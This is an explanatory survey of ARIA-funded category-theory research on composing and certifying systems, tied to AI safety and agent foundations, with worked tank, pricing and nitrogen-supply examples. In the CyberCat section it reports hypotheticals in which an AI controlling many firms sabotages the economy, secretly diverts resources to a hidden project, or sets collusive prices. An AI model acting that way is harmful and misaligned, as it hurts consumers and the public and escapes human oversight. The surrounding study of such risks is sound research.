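The theory is "double" because it has two directions, wirings that build larger systems and maps that compare systems. LocalCharts' *Double-operadic systems theory*, a short reference entry, defines the theory as a structure for composing and comparing models.

### What the composition results guarantee

Connecting systems of one kind gives another system of that kind, and the order of assembly doesn't matter. For example, connecting tanks 1 and 2 and then adding tank 3 gives the same system as connecting tanks 2 and 3 first.

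Maps compose along wirings too. Suppose one engineer works out how tank 1's level changes over an hour, and another works out how tank 2's level changes for a given inflow. If that inflow matches the outflow the first engineer found, the two histories together are a correct history of the pair, and nobody has to solve the combined equations from scratch.

The doctrines also produce translations between systems theories, which, like functors, respect composition up to a change of labels. An engineer can therefore move a model into another language without rechecking every connection, as long as the translation meets the theory's conditions. DOTS doesn't supply a translation between any two languages, so somebody still has to find one.

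Libkind and Myers acknowledge that facts about a system's parts sometimes determine only some of the whole's behaviour, and researchers then have to study what those facts leave out.

### What came before

Earlier categorical theories of systems did some of this. An operad is a list of patterns for wiring several systems into one, while a monoidal category treats each system as a process with an input end and an output end. Neither includes maps between systems. John Baez and three colleagues added maps to the operad approach in 2017, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis allowed the interfaces to differ, but still divided them into inputs and outputs, a division that suits pipes better than electrical circuits.

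| Approach | How systems connect | Maps between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Operads | By any wiring pattern | None |
| Monoidal categories | End to end or side by side | None |
| Baez and colleagues | By any wiring pattern | Only if the interfaces are identical |
| Courser | End to end or side by side | Yes |
| DOTS | By any wiring pattern | Yes |

Myers's earlier version, double categorical systems theory, already had both wirings and maps. He set it out in his 2021 book, and it gave his ARIA project its title. DOTS combines it with the operad approach and generalises the result. In a comment on Baez's post about the programme, Capucci wrote that much of the category theorists' work combines existing methods and that most of the novelty is in doing it all at once.

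### A proof about the two tanks

The total in the tanks never rises, and the proof needs only a few facts:

- Tank 1's level changes at minus its outflow, because nothing flows in.
- Tank 2's level changes at its inflow minus its outflow.
- No outflow is ever negative.
- The pipe delivers to tank 2 exactly what leaves tank 1.

Adding the two changes gives −(outflow 1) + (inflow 2) − (outflow 2). The pipe makes outflow 1 equal to inflow 2, so the first two terms cancel and leave −(outflow 2), which can't be positive. With the numbers above, the sum is −4 + 4 − 1 = −1.

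The proof doesn't use the rates of a half and a quarter, so it still holds if an engineer fits a different valve to either tank, as long as the four facts remain true. Since the total starts at 12 and never rises, tank 2 can't overflow if it has room for 12 units.

In this style of wiring diagram, one output can feed several inputs, which makes sense for a sensor reading but not for water. Suppose tank 1's outflow feeds both tank 2 and an empty third tank. Both receive 4 units a minute, and the total amount of water changes at −4 + 3 + 4 = +3 units a minute. Each tank still behaves correctly, but the wiring creates water, so a proof has to check the connections as well as the parts.

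Capucci and Myers (2026) turn this into a general rule in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. For a state machine, an engineer chooses a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. The machine has a certificate if a safe state and an allowed input always lead to a safe state, and every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee. A wiring has a certificate if the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole. When all the parts and the wiring have certificates, so does the combined system.

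For differential equations they replace yes-or-no conditions with quantities, much as the tank proof uses amounts of water. The tanks follow the pattern of their theorem but aren't a case of it. The theorem covers systems that settle near a resting point when disturbances are small, and it requires smooth functions on a region surrounding that point. For the tanks, that region would include negative amounts of water, which a tank can't hold.

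Knowing that the total never rises doesn't prove that the tanks will empty. When tank 2 is empty and tank 1 holds 8 units, the total isn't falling, because tank 2 gains everything tank 1 loses. The quantity 2x₁ + x₂, however, always falls at a quarter of its value per minute, so after 12 minutes it has dropped from 20 to less than 1, and the tanks hold less than 1 unit between them. Capucci and Myers track how much each connection weakens a certificate, an amount they call slack. Slack adds up as engineers connect more parts, and the method proves stability only if the slack doesn't use up all the decay.

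Under another of their rules, if a detailed system maps to a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler system gives a certificate for the detailed one. The imaginary tank y never holds more than 20 units, so 2x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 20, and tank 1 never holds more than 10.

### Capucci's logic for specifications

Myers's *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory* gives such a theory three tasks: designing complex systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying desirable behaviour and checking for it. Capucci's ARIA project, which ARIA lists as "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages", concerns the third. The paper on certificates came out of that grant and a separate one to Myers. The certified systems in that paper form a systems theory with the same wirings and maps, and dropping the certificates gives back the ordinary systems. Libkind and Myers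 proposed this as future work in 2025, and Myers presented an early version that May in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*.

So far, the certificates can only show that a system stays within a safe set of states. They can't show, for example, that a town's pump eventually works again after every breakdown, because that concerns a whole history instead of a single state. Capucci and Myers plan to handle such requirements with supermartingale certificates, which other researchers on the programme study for systems that involve chance. Their general construction also doesn't cover the differential equations, which needed a separate one. Building software that checks real models with the rules is also future work.

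*Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026), a set of slides for a Topos Institute seminar in August 2026, works on writing the certificates in a formal language. People usually state a property, such as "there is a state that action z leaves unchanged", informally and from outside the system. Nachmany wants to state it as a formula inside the theory, so that the rules for connecting systems also apply to the formula. The slides do this for regular logic, whose formulas can use "and", "there exists" and equality. Regular logic can express the property about z, but it can't state that a pump is either running or broken, because it has no "or". A colleague was working on stronger logics. Nachmany's next steps include giving examples of certificates for particular machines and showing that each formula holds exactly when the intended property does.

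### The categorical core and alifib

By September 2026, Amar Hadzihasanovic, one of the builders of the categorical core according to Azimuth, had produced alifib, a programming language and proof assistant. He describes it in a post in ARIA's online notebook for the programme. The post doesn't use the name "categorical core", so alifib may be only part of the core.

Programs in alifib are diagrams. In the simplest example, the data are words made of the letters a and b, and the only rule replaces "ab" with "ba". Starting from abab, the software finds two places where the rule applies. If the user picks the first, the word becomes baab. Two more replacements give baba and then bbaa, where the rule no longer applies. As the user works, alifib builds a two-dimensional diagram with the starting word along one edge, the final word along the opposite edge, and the three replacements between them.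 The diagram is a complete record of the run, and the software can check it and use it in further calculations. Another example calculates 57 × (12 + 30) and returns a diagram of the whole calculation, with the answer, 2394, at its edge.

Hadzihasanovic wants users to be able to verify what a program did as well as what its author meant it to do. Ordinary proof assistants can certify a program, but users must still trust the compiler and the machine it runs on. AI agents can also use alifib through a standard connection. They can suggest any step, because a small program accepts or rejects each one, as the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's plan would check certificates.

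Alifib works and runs in a browser, and a paper on it was under review. Its published examples are words, arithmetic and pure category theory. None models a physical system, so more work is needed before alifib could be used to prove something about a water tank.

### Coloured Petri nets

Baez expected Jade Master to build the coloured Petri nets, one of the programme's example applications. A plain Petri net records which events can happen and in what order, but not how long they take or how likely they are. The version ARIA supports adds random delays, data attached to each token, and quantities that change continuously, with or without random noise. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the chance of a mid-air collision, which is too rare to measure by testing.

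A post that ARIA published on 3 September 2026 models a company that delivers liquid nitrogen. The customer's tank holds up to 54 units, and when the level falls to 15, the supplier sends 12 more. In a variant, the supplier sends a delivery after the customer has used 8 units. This rule has a flaw, because some nitrogen always boils off. If the customer has used 7 units when the rest boils away, production stops before the eighth unit is used, so no order goes out and the factory never restarts. The plain Petri net is enough to find this flaw.

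The extra features are needed to answer questions about time. Suppose one tanker serves two customers. The busier customer's tank loses 0.96 units an hour, so a reserve of 16 units lasts about 17 hours. If the tanker has just left for the other customer, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the busier customer. The trip then takes 19 hours, and the tank runs dry before the tanker arrives. Later versions add oxygen tankers, which can't carry nitrogen, and a relief valve that opens when pressure builds up. A separate model of truck maintenance has eight trucks, each with 19 pieces of data.

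These models run in a tool called Petrinaut and are the programme's most practical published example of world models. But a simulation only estimates how often a tank runs dry, and a guarantee would also need a certificate.

The models also show why the theory is hard to turn into general software. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design proposal for CatColab, Patterson (2026) concedes that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, don't usefully fit the software's design, which treats every model as a category. He proposes adding a simpler kind of model alongside the existing kind.

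### The missing 300 pages

Myers and his colleagues were due to finish their 300-page account of the whole design by September 2026, but there was no public sign of it by late November. No post on the Topos Institute blog up to 25 November announces it, and ARIA's notebook had only three posts in early September, on Petri nets, alifib and supply chains. The team may have given ARIA a draft privately, or the account may be late. Until it appears, readers have to piece the design together from the 2025 paper, the paper on certificates and a series of talks. It is hard to tell from these how alifib and the Petri nets are meant to fit into DOTS.

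### How close this is to categorical cybernetics

Both subjects use lenses. For Capucci and Myers, a tank is a lens whose forward map turns its level into an outflow and whose backward map turns its level and inflow into a rate of change. For tank 2, the forward map sends 4 to 1, and the backward map sends a level of 4 and an inflow of 4 to +3. The same rule for composing lenses is used to connect tanks and to chain learners. In DOTS, however, only one of the three families uses lenses, and Petri nets don't use them. Another difference is that a tank receives only water, while a learner receives a correction and a player receives a payoff, both of which depend on how well they did.

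DOTS covers uncertainty fairly well. It includes state machines whose next state is random, and others whose next state could be anything in a given range. It can also describe an agent that sees only part of the state, and Capucci and Myers want to develop this example further. But when an engineer places two random systems side by side, the standard rule treats them as independent. This is wrong for two pumps on one power supply, because a power cut stops both at once. The earlier guarantee for the town's tank contained the same mistake. The engineer can avoid it by adding the power supply as a third system connected to both pumps, but must think to do so.

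Learning is harder to fit into DOTS. The learner p × x from the first section can be treated as a system whose state is its weight, but its prediction also depends on the input it has just received. In the state machines DOTS uses, the output can depend only on the state, so the learner would have to store the input and output its prediction one step later. In a chain of ten such learners, the first would receive its correction only after about 20 steps. Parametrised lenses avoid the delay because the prediction and the correction belong to the same step.

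The theory doesn't yet describe agents that pursue goals. It includes Markov decision processes, which give a reward at each step, but it doesn't make the agent choose the action with the highest reward. A specification such as "the tank never runs dry" is the engineer's goal, and the controller may have been built in any way. Open games include a rule for which choices a player accepts. In 2023 Myers listed them among the systems his theory should cover, but they aren't among the constructions listed in Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper. Capucci and Myers's work on triple categories, which add a direction for controllers, is the most direct attempt to close this gap, but Baez doesn't mention it in his summary of the narrowed programme. In ARIA's gas and truck models, decisions follow fixed rules such as reorder levels, without neural networks.

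## How these groups relate to AI safety research

The mathematics that ARIA funded describes a water tank more easily than an agent with goals. Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research, looks for mathematical theories of what such agents are, what kinds are possible and what they will do. Agent foundations researchers and category theorists have a few funders, people and mathematical tools in common, but the two communities developed separately and want different things from their theories.

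### Kosoy's theory of agents

The clearest overlap is Vanessa Kosoy's project *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, which ARIA funded alongside the category theorists' projects. Kosoy worked in software, mostly on computer vision, before she turned to the risks of advanced AI. In an interview with Will Petillo for *Guardians of Alignment*, she said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began to support her after she posted her ideas on the forum LessWrong. Money from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her work on them full time.

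Kosoy calls a system an agent if it has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it belongs to and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description into an exact definition that covers people as well as machines. Part of her reason is an argument, which she credits to Nate Soares, that a long enough search for systems that succeed in an open world will find capable agents, as evolution did. The search has no similar tendency to find human values, which are a tiny part of the values an agent could have. Trial and error could therefore produce powerful AI long before anyone knows how to give it human values.

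One of Kosoy's starting points is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. She is developing the parts she thinks such theories lack, including infra-Bayesianism, which is for agents that can't settle on a single probability.

Suppose an agent can either take a certain reward of 6 or use a machine that gives 10 if it works and nothing if it fails. The machine's chance of working is somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. An agent that assumes the middle value, 70 percent, expects 7 from the machine and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst-case expected reward, which is 5 for the machine, so it takes the 6.

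ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals welcomed mathematics of this kind, listing "imprecise probability" among its themes and recommending sets of probabilities as a simple way to combine known chances with unknown ones. In the same programme, Sam Staton's team of category theorists at Oxford planned to use imprecise probability to put bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour, according to the project summary that Baez reproduced. So Kosoy and the Oxford team were interested in the same mathematical objects. It isn't public whether they used each other's results. ARIA planned to ask its teams about that twice a year in a confidential survey. Kosoy names learning theory, algorithmic information theory and control theory as her tools, but not category theory.

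ARIA lists her project as closed. The 2024 call funded first-round projects only until September 2025 and required a new proposal for the second round, so hers probably ended with its first contract.

### Other people and money

Two of Kosoy's funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and ARIA, also supported the Topos Institute. Edward Kmett, a MIRI researcher, sat on the institute's first board. A LessWrong user pointed out that the institute hosted talks by Scott Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, who have both worked on theories of agents.

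Garrabrant had used category theory himself in 2020, while at MIRI, to develop Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each thing the rest of the world could do, and an outcome in each cell. Maps between the tables let researchers compare different ways of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. A frame has no payoffs, so it describes what an agent can bring about but not what the agent wants.

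Nora Ammann, the director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, came to it from the safety community. She had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, originally called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which ran fellowships pairing researchers from fields such as biology and economics with mentors in AI safety. Categorical cybernetics starts from a similar hunch, that brains, markets and machines have something in common. PIBBSS recruited scientists who study real examples, while the category theorists look for a common notation. Under Ammann's direction, the ARIA programme has turned to verified software, so it has less need for a theory of agents.

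MIRI has also moved away from mathematics. Kosoy told Petillo that it had switched to outreach and policy because people there think advanced AI will arrive before the theory is ready. She disagreed because she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away. She also argued that delaying AI through regulation only helps if someone uses the time to build the theory. The category theorists' work may also come too late if it takes ten years to mature.

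### What the CyberCat Institute has written about safety

The CyberCat Institute's motto is "Governance and control for the age of AI". It says it develops theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions. It has filed three blog posts under "AI safety", all published within 14 weeks between December 2023 and March 2024.

#### Economic decisions made by AI

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) is about AI systems that set prices, trade or manage supply chains. The institute warns that decisions which look independent may have a common source, for example when competing firms buy pricing software from the same supplier or thousands of people consult the same language model.

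Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 1 per unit. Ten customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 4, each earns 5 × 3 = 15. A shop that cuts its price to 3 wins all ten customers and earns 10 × 2 = 20, so independent shops won't stay at 4. If both charge 3, each earns 10, and a cut to 2 would also earn 10, so neither gains by changing its price. A single AI that sets both prices has no reason to undercut itself, so it can keep both at 4 and earn 30 in total instead of 20.

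The institute cites a 2020 study in which simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the equilibrium. The institute's researchers found that this result depended heavily on the training method and disappeared when they trained the algorithms independently in simulated markets. This is the only empirical finding in the three posts, which include no figures for it.

The rest is a research proposal. In the Open Game Engine, an analyst can change how one player makes decisions without rewriting the rest of the model, so a language model could replace an ordinary optimiser. The institute wanted to run such simulations to give regulators better evidence. It also considered an AI that has gained control of many firms and has a goal of its own. It thought sabotage by such an AI could cause a deep recession, but that humanity would recover. It was more worried about an AI that slowly diverts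 resources to a secret project, and cited the US government's secret purchases for the first nuclear weapons as a precedent.

The proposal lists no funder. A possible sequel, published in April 2024, is filed under economics and supply chains but not AI safety. The institute later worked on algorithmic pricing, but as a supplier, in its pilot project for an airline.

#### Safe machines with unsafe neighbours

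The second post, *How to stay locally safe in a global world* (Master, 2023), uses mathematics to examine whether a machine stays safe when other machines can affect it. The CyberCat Institute (2024) reposted it in January.

To check a single machine, one lists its starting states, adds every state that can follow them, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The machine is safe if the list contains only safe states. For example, a pump might be running, paused or broken, with only "broken" being unsafe. On its own, the pump alternates between running and paused, so it passes. If it is connected to a maintenance computer, a paused pump can start a software update, which can break it. The list then grows from "running" to "paused", "updating" and "broken", so the pump fails.

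Master draws the machines as points and their influences as arrows. Under her theorem, the pump is safe exactly when every route along the arrows from the pump back to itself leads from the pump's starting states to safe ones. Here, one route pauses the pump, passes through the computer and returns to the pump, ending at "broken". Master described her proof as "half-completed".

The theorem's statement needs a small correction. Her definition requires every state the combined system can reach to be one of the pump's safe states. The computer's states aren't states of the pump, so almost any connected machine would fail. If the definition covers only the pump's own states, the theorem is true, and one can prove it by following the routes one step at a time.

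The repaired theorem still saves little work, because the arrows can form loops, which leave infinitely many routes to check. The model also allows the whole system only one state at a time, either the pump's or the computer's, so it can't describe a pump that runs during an update. The later certificates by Capucci and Myers cover parts that run at the same time. Nothing in the post is specific to AI, but it has a closer link to a funded programme than the other two do, because Master went on to lead projects for ARIA. ARIA funded her work on a programming language and on Petri nets, though, not this theorem.

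#### Preferences built into a network

The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) builds on the position paper about categorical deep learning, which shows how to design a layer that obeys a constraint, such as ignoring the order of its inputs, whatever its weights are. The institute wants to do the same with preferences. A designer would choose which states of the world to bring about or avoid, and the architecture would guarantee that the network acts accordingly, no matter what it learns. The institute proposes this guarantee as a first line of defence, before methods that supervise a system, interpret it or restrict it once it is in use.

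Suppose a network controls a pump that can add 0, 10 or 20 units to a tank that holds 100. The designer could add a final step that removes any choice that would take the level above 100. With 85 units in the tank, the network could never choose 20, whatever its weights. But if the gauge shows 85 when the tank really holds 92, the network may add 10 and overflow the tank. The institute acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's model of the world. It hoped that agents could learn accurate models through reinforcement learning, and was less optimistic about Dalrymple's plan to have people build them.

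The institute wrote that the research would have to start with the relation between a preference, which actions serve, and a loss, which training reduces. Softmax, a formula that many networks use to turn scores into probabilities, illustrates the difference. It turns scores of 2 and 0 into about 88 and 12 percent, so a network that samples from those probabilities will favour the first action but still take the second about one time in eight.

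The post contains no theorem or experiment. The institute said it had no funding for the project and was looking for some, and the project was not on its list in July 2026. A LessWrong user has suggested something similar for moral rules. For example, a network that judges an embezzlement case should treat the suspect the same way if only the name changes. The user admitted not knowing how to build this into a network. A commenter warned that networks with built-in symmetries are often more capable too, which is a drawback for anyone who wants safety to advance faster than capability.

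The institute's interest in AI went beyond safety. In the same months, it published a post on inference that ends by proposing a way to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks.

### How safety researchers have received category theory

Few safety researchers have written about this work, and most of what exists is a handful of comments on LessWrong. In a 2024 discussion of Symbolica there, one user bet against any great commercial success, citing the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Another replied that the lesson favours learning, and Symbolica's networks would still learn. A third thought that structured methods could be valuable for writing code and proving theorems but had a poor record on messier tasks. Dalrymple counts category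 theory among the general methods that Sutton favours.

Dalrymple's plan also puzzled some readers. One, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, could not understand a reference to an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" in a post about the plan. The reader asked Kosoy, who could not guess its meaning either. This made the reader sceptical, since the only familiar part of the plan seemed to be nonsense. The reader also believed that Dalrymple's team was among the best-funded in AI safety and was surprised never to hear about it. Another user guessed that "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" meant a test of the gatekeeper in a video game. One confusing phrase is little evidence about the mathematics, but it shows how poorly the plan had been explained to its natural readers.

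#### A common language or a translation

Category theorists hope to give everyone who studies agents a common language. Lenses can describe the players that economists study, the controllers that engineers study, and the learners that machine learning researchers study. Toby St. Clere Smithe, who started from neuroscience, wrote in a comment on Baez's February 2025 post that he had "a fairly neat story" about what an agent is. ARIA made a similar case for mathematical modelling more widely in its 2024 call, where it described the field's division into groups that don't know each other's concepts as part of the problem.

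An obvious complaint is that the translations only reproduce what people already knew. Lenses recover backpropagation, open games recover Nash equilibria, and optics recover value iteration. A safety researcher wants to know what a trained system will do next, and a new description of its training doesn't provide that.

One reply is that a good language can be very useful even if it contains no new facts. In its call, ARIA compares its hopes with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which described databases as tables with a small set of operations and led to the query language SQL. That comparison sets a high standard, because Codd's idea spread through software that businesses used every day, while the tools from the Topos Institute and ARIA have few known users outside their own circle.

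Capucci replied more modestly, in a comment on Baez's blog, that the novelty of ARIA's theory work lies mostly in combining existing methods. This is a fair defence of an engineering toolkit, but a weaker defence of a theory of agents.

The best answer to the complaint would be a new theorem about agents. Capucci, Virgo and their colleagues come closest with their result on the beliefs of successful controllers. It addresses the kind of question agent foundations researchers ask about what a successful agent must have inside it.

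A common notation won't settle one disagreement about agency. Kosoy wants a definition that determines whether an algorithm is an agent. The founding paper of categorical cybernetics instead treats agency as a feature of the model someone chooses, so the same algorithm could be an agent in one diagram and an ordinary process in another.

### The argument over working on AI

Baez wrote in the February 2025 post that he avoids AI because he instinctively dislikes hot topics and thinks AI at present mainly makes rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He was glad the UK was funding safeguards and thought good mathematicians would improve the safeguards' chances of success. But he was pessimistic overall, because safety seemed to be losing out to the race to build AI quickly. That month, the UK and the US had declined to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris.

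Colin Rust replied to him on the same blog in August that any safety technique can also make AI more capable. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He still thought that people who aim at safety are more likely to achieve it than people who aim at capability. Baez agreed with the comparison but was still wavering between steering powerful mathematics towards good uses and avoiding it altogether. He was reluctant to develop it without trying to influence how people use it.

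Tom Leinster, a category theorist who writes on the same blog, asked David Corfield what it was like to work for ARIA. Leinster was suspicious of the agency's management jargon and its apparent links to the military and intelligence world, and had read that it was meant to be a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Corfield, whose philosophical project ARIA funds, replied that it had mostly been fun discussing ideas with other category theorists and that he had seen nothing troubling.

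Corfield's reply is an honest account of the theory meetings, but it isn't evidence of who will use the results. Since then, ARIA has appointed a chief executive who used to lead a DARPA programme, and Safeguarded AI has turned to cybersecurity. Verified software is mainly defensive, but armed forces need it as much as hospitals do. The 2024 call also required the theory teams to publish their work under permissive licences, so ARIA can't prevent anyone from using it for weapons. The Topos Institute had long faced the question of military use, because the US Air Force had funded it for years.

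Julian Rohrhuber compared category theorists with the nuclear physicists of the 1950s in a message that Baez reposted. He drew on an essay by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who argued that cryptographers can't separate their work from politics. The physicists' public warnings helped bring about the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Rogaway wanted his field to work towards something similar. Rohrhuber thought the argument applied strongly to category theorists because AI is part of "an arms race of sorts". He asked them to reflect on this but didn't propose a boycott.

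Capucci replies to Baez that the UK programme is doing a new kind of control theory. His argument is partly about the term "AI", which he says used to cover a much broader field before companies that sell chatbots took it over. He thinks mathematicians shouldn't abandon the useful parts of that field because the term has changed. His reply answers Baez's objection to commercial AI fairly well, but not Rohrhuber's, because control theory is also used to guide missiles.

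Some readers rejected the terms of the debate. Jeffery Winkler called the fear of an AI takeover "utterly ridiculous" and wanted people to focus on armed drones, self-driving cars and students who cheat. Alexander Prähauser argued that attempts to control AI under capitalism will fail and become authoritarian.

### Who is doing safety research

ARIA wanted its money to change what people worked on, so its 2024 call required applicants to choose a problem that was plausibly critical to the programme and to explain how it differed from what they would have studied anyway. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory work and expected to spend £1.9 million on the second phase, together about 9 percent of the programme's budget.

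The groups' work varies in how closely it relates to AI safety. Six of the 22 project titles on ARIA's list mention safety, safe AI or safeguarded AI, but a project can be relevant without a title that shows it. One aim of Filippo Bonchi's *Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics*, for example, is to put numerical limits on the behaviour of systems that nobody can look inside. Corfield told Leinster that he was also reserving time for the philosopher Charles Peirce, a subject with no obvious link to AI safety.

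| Group | Describes its work as AI safety | Money meant for AI safety | Recent work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Yes | Provides it | Yes, now mainly verified software |
| GLAIVE | Yes, as AI verification | ARIA | Languages and proofs for verification |
| Topos Institute | In part | ARIA and donors concerned with AI risk | General systems theory, mostly through the Oxford office |
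| CyberCat Institute | In part | None known | No safety posts since March 2024 |
| Strathclyde group | No | One ARIA award | One project, on verified machine learning |
| Applied Category Theory conferences | No | None known | Some talks |
| Symbolica | No | None known | None published |

Only Safeguarded AI and GLAIVE, the Glasgow lab that Master started for the programme, exist mainly for AI safety. The Topos Institute is the main example of a group that takes safety money for related work. Its researchers were developing their systems theory before ARIA existed, and it would be just as useful for epidemics or power grids. That doesn't mean the institute misled anyone, because Dalrymple had asked for a general modelling language.

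The CyberCat Institute's relation to AI safety is less clear. Its motto and its three posts suggest an interest in safety, but its stated priority is creating companies. The same researchers could return to the subject if somebody funded the work. They could most easily start with the simulations of AI pricing, since they already have the software. Symbolica once promised models that people could inspect and verify, which would have helped safety researchers. It now sells software that gives other companies' models more tools and more freedom to act.
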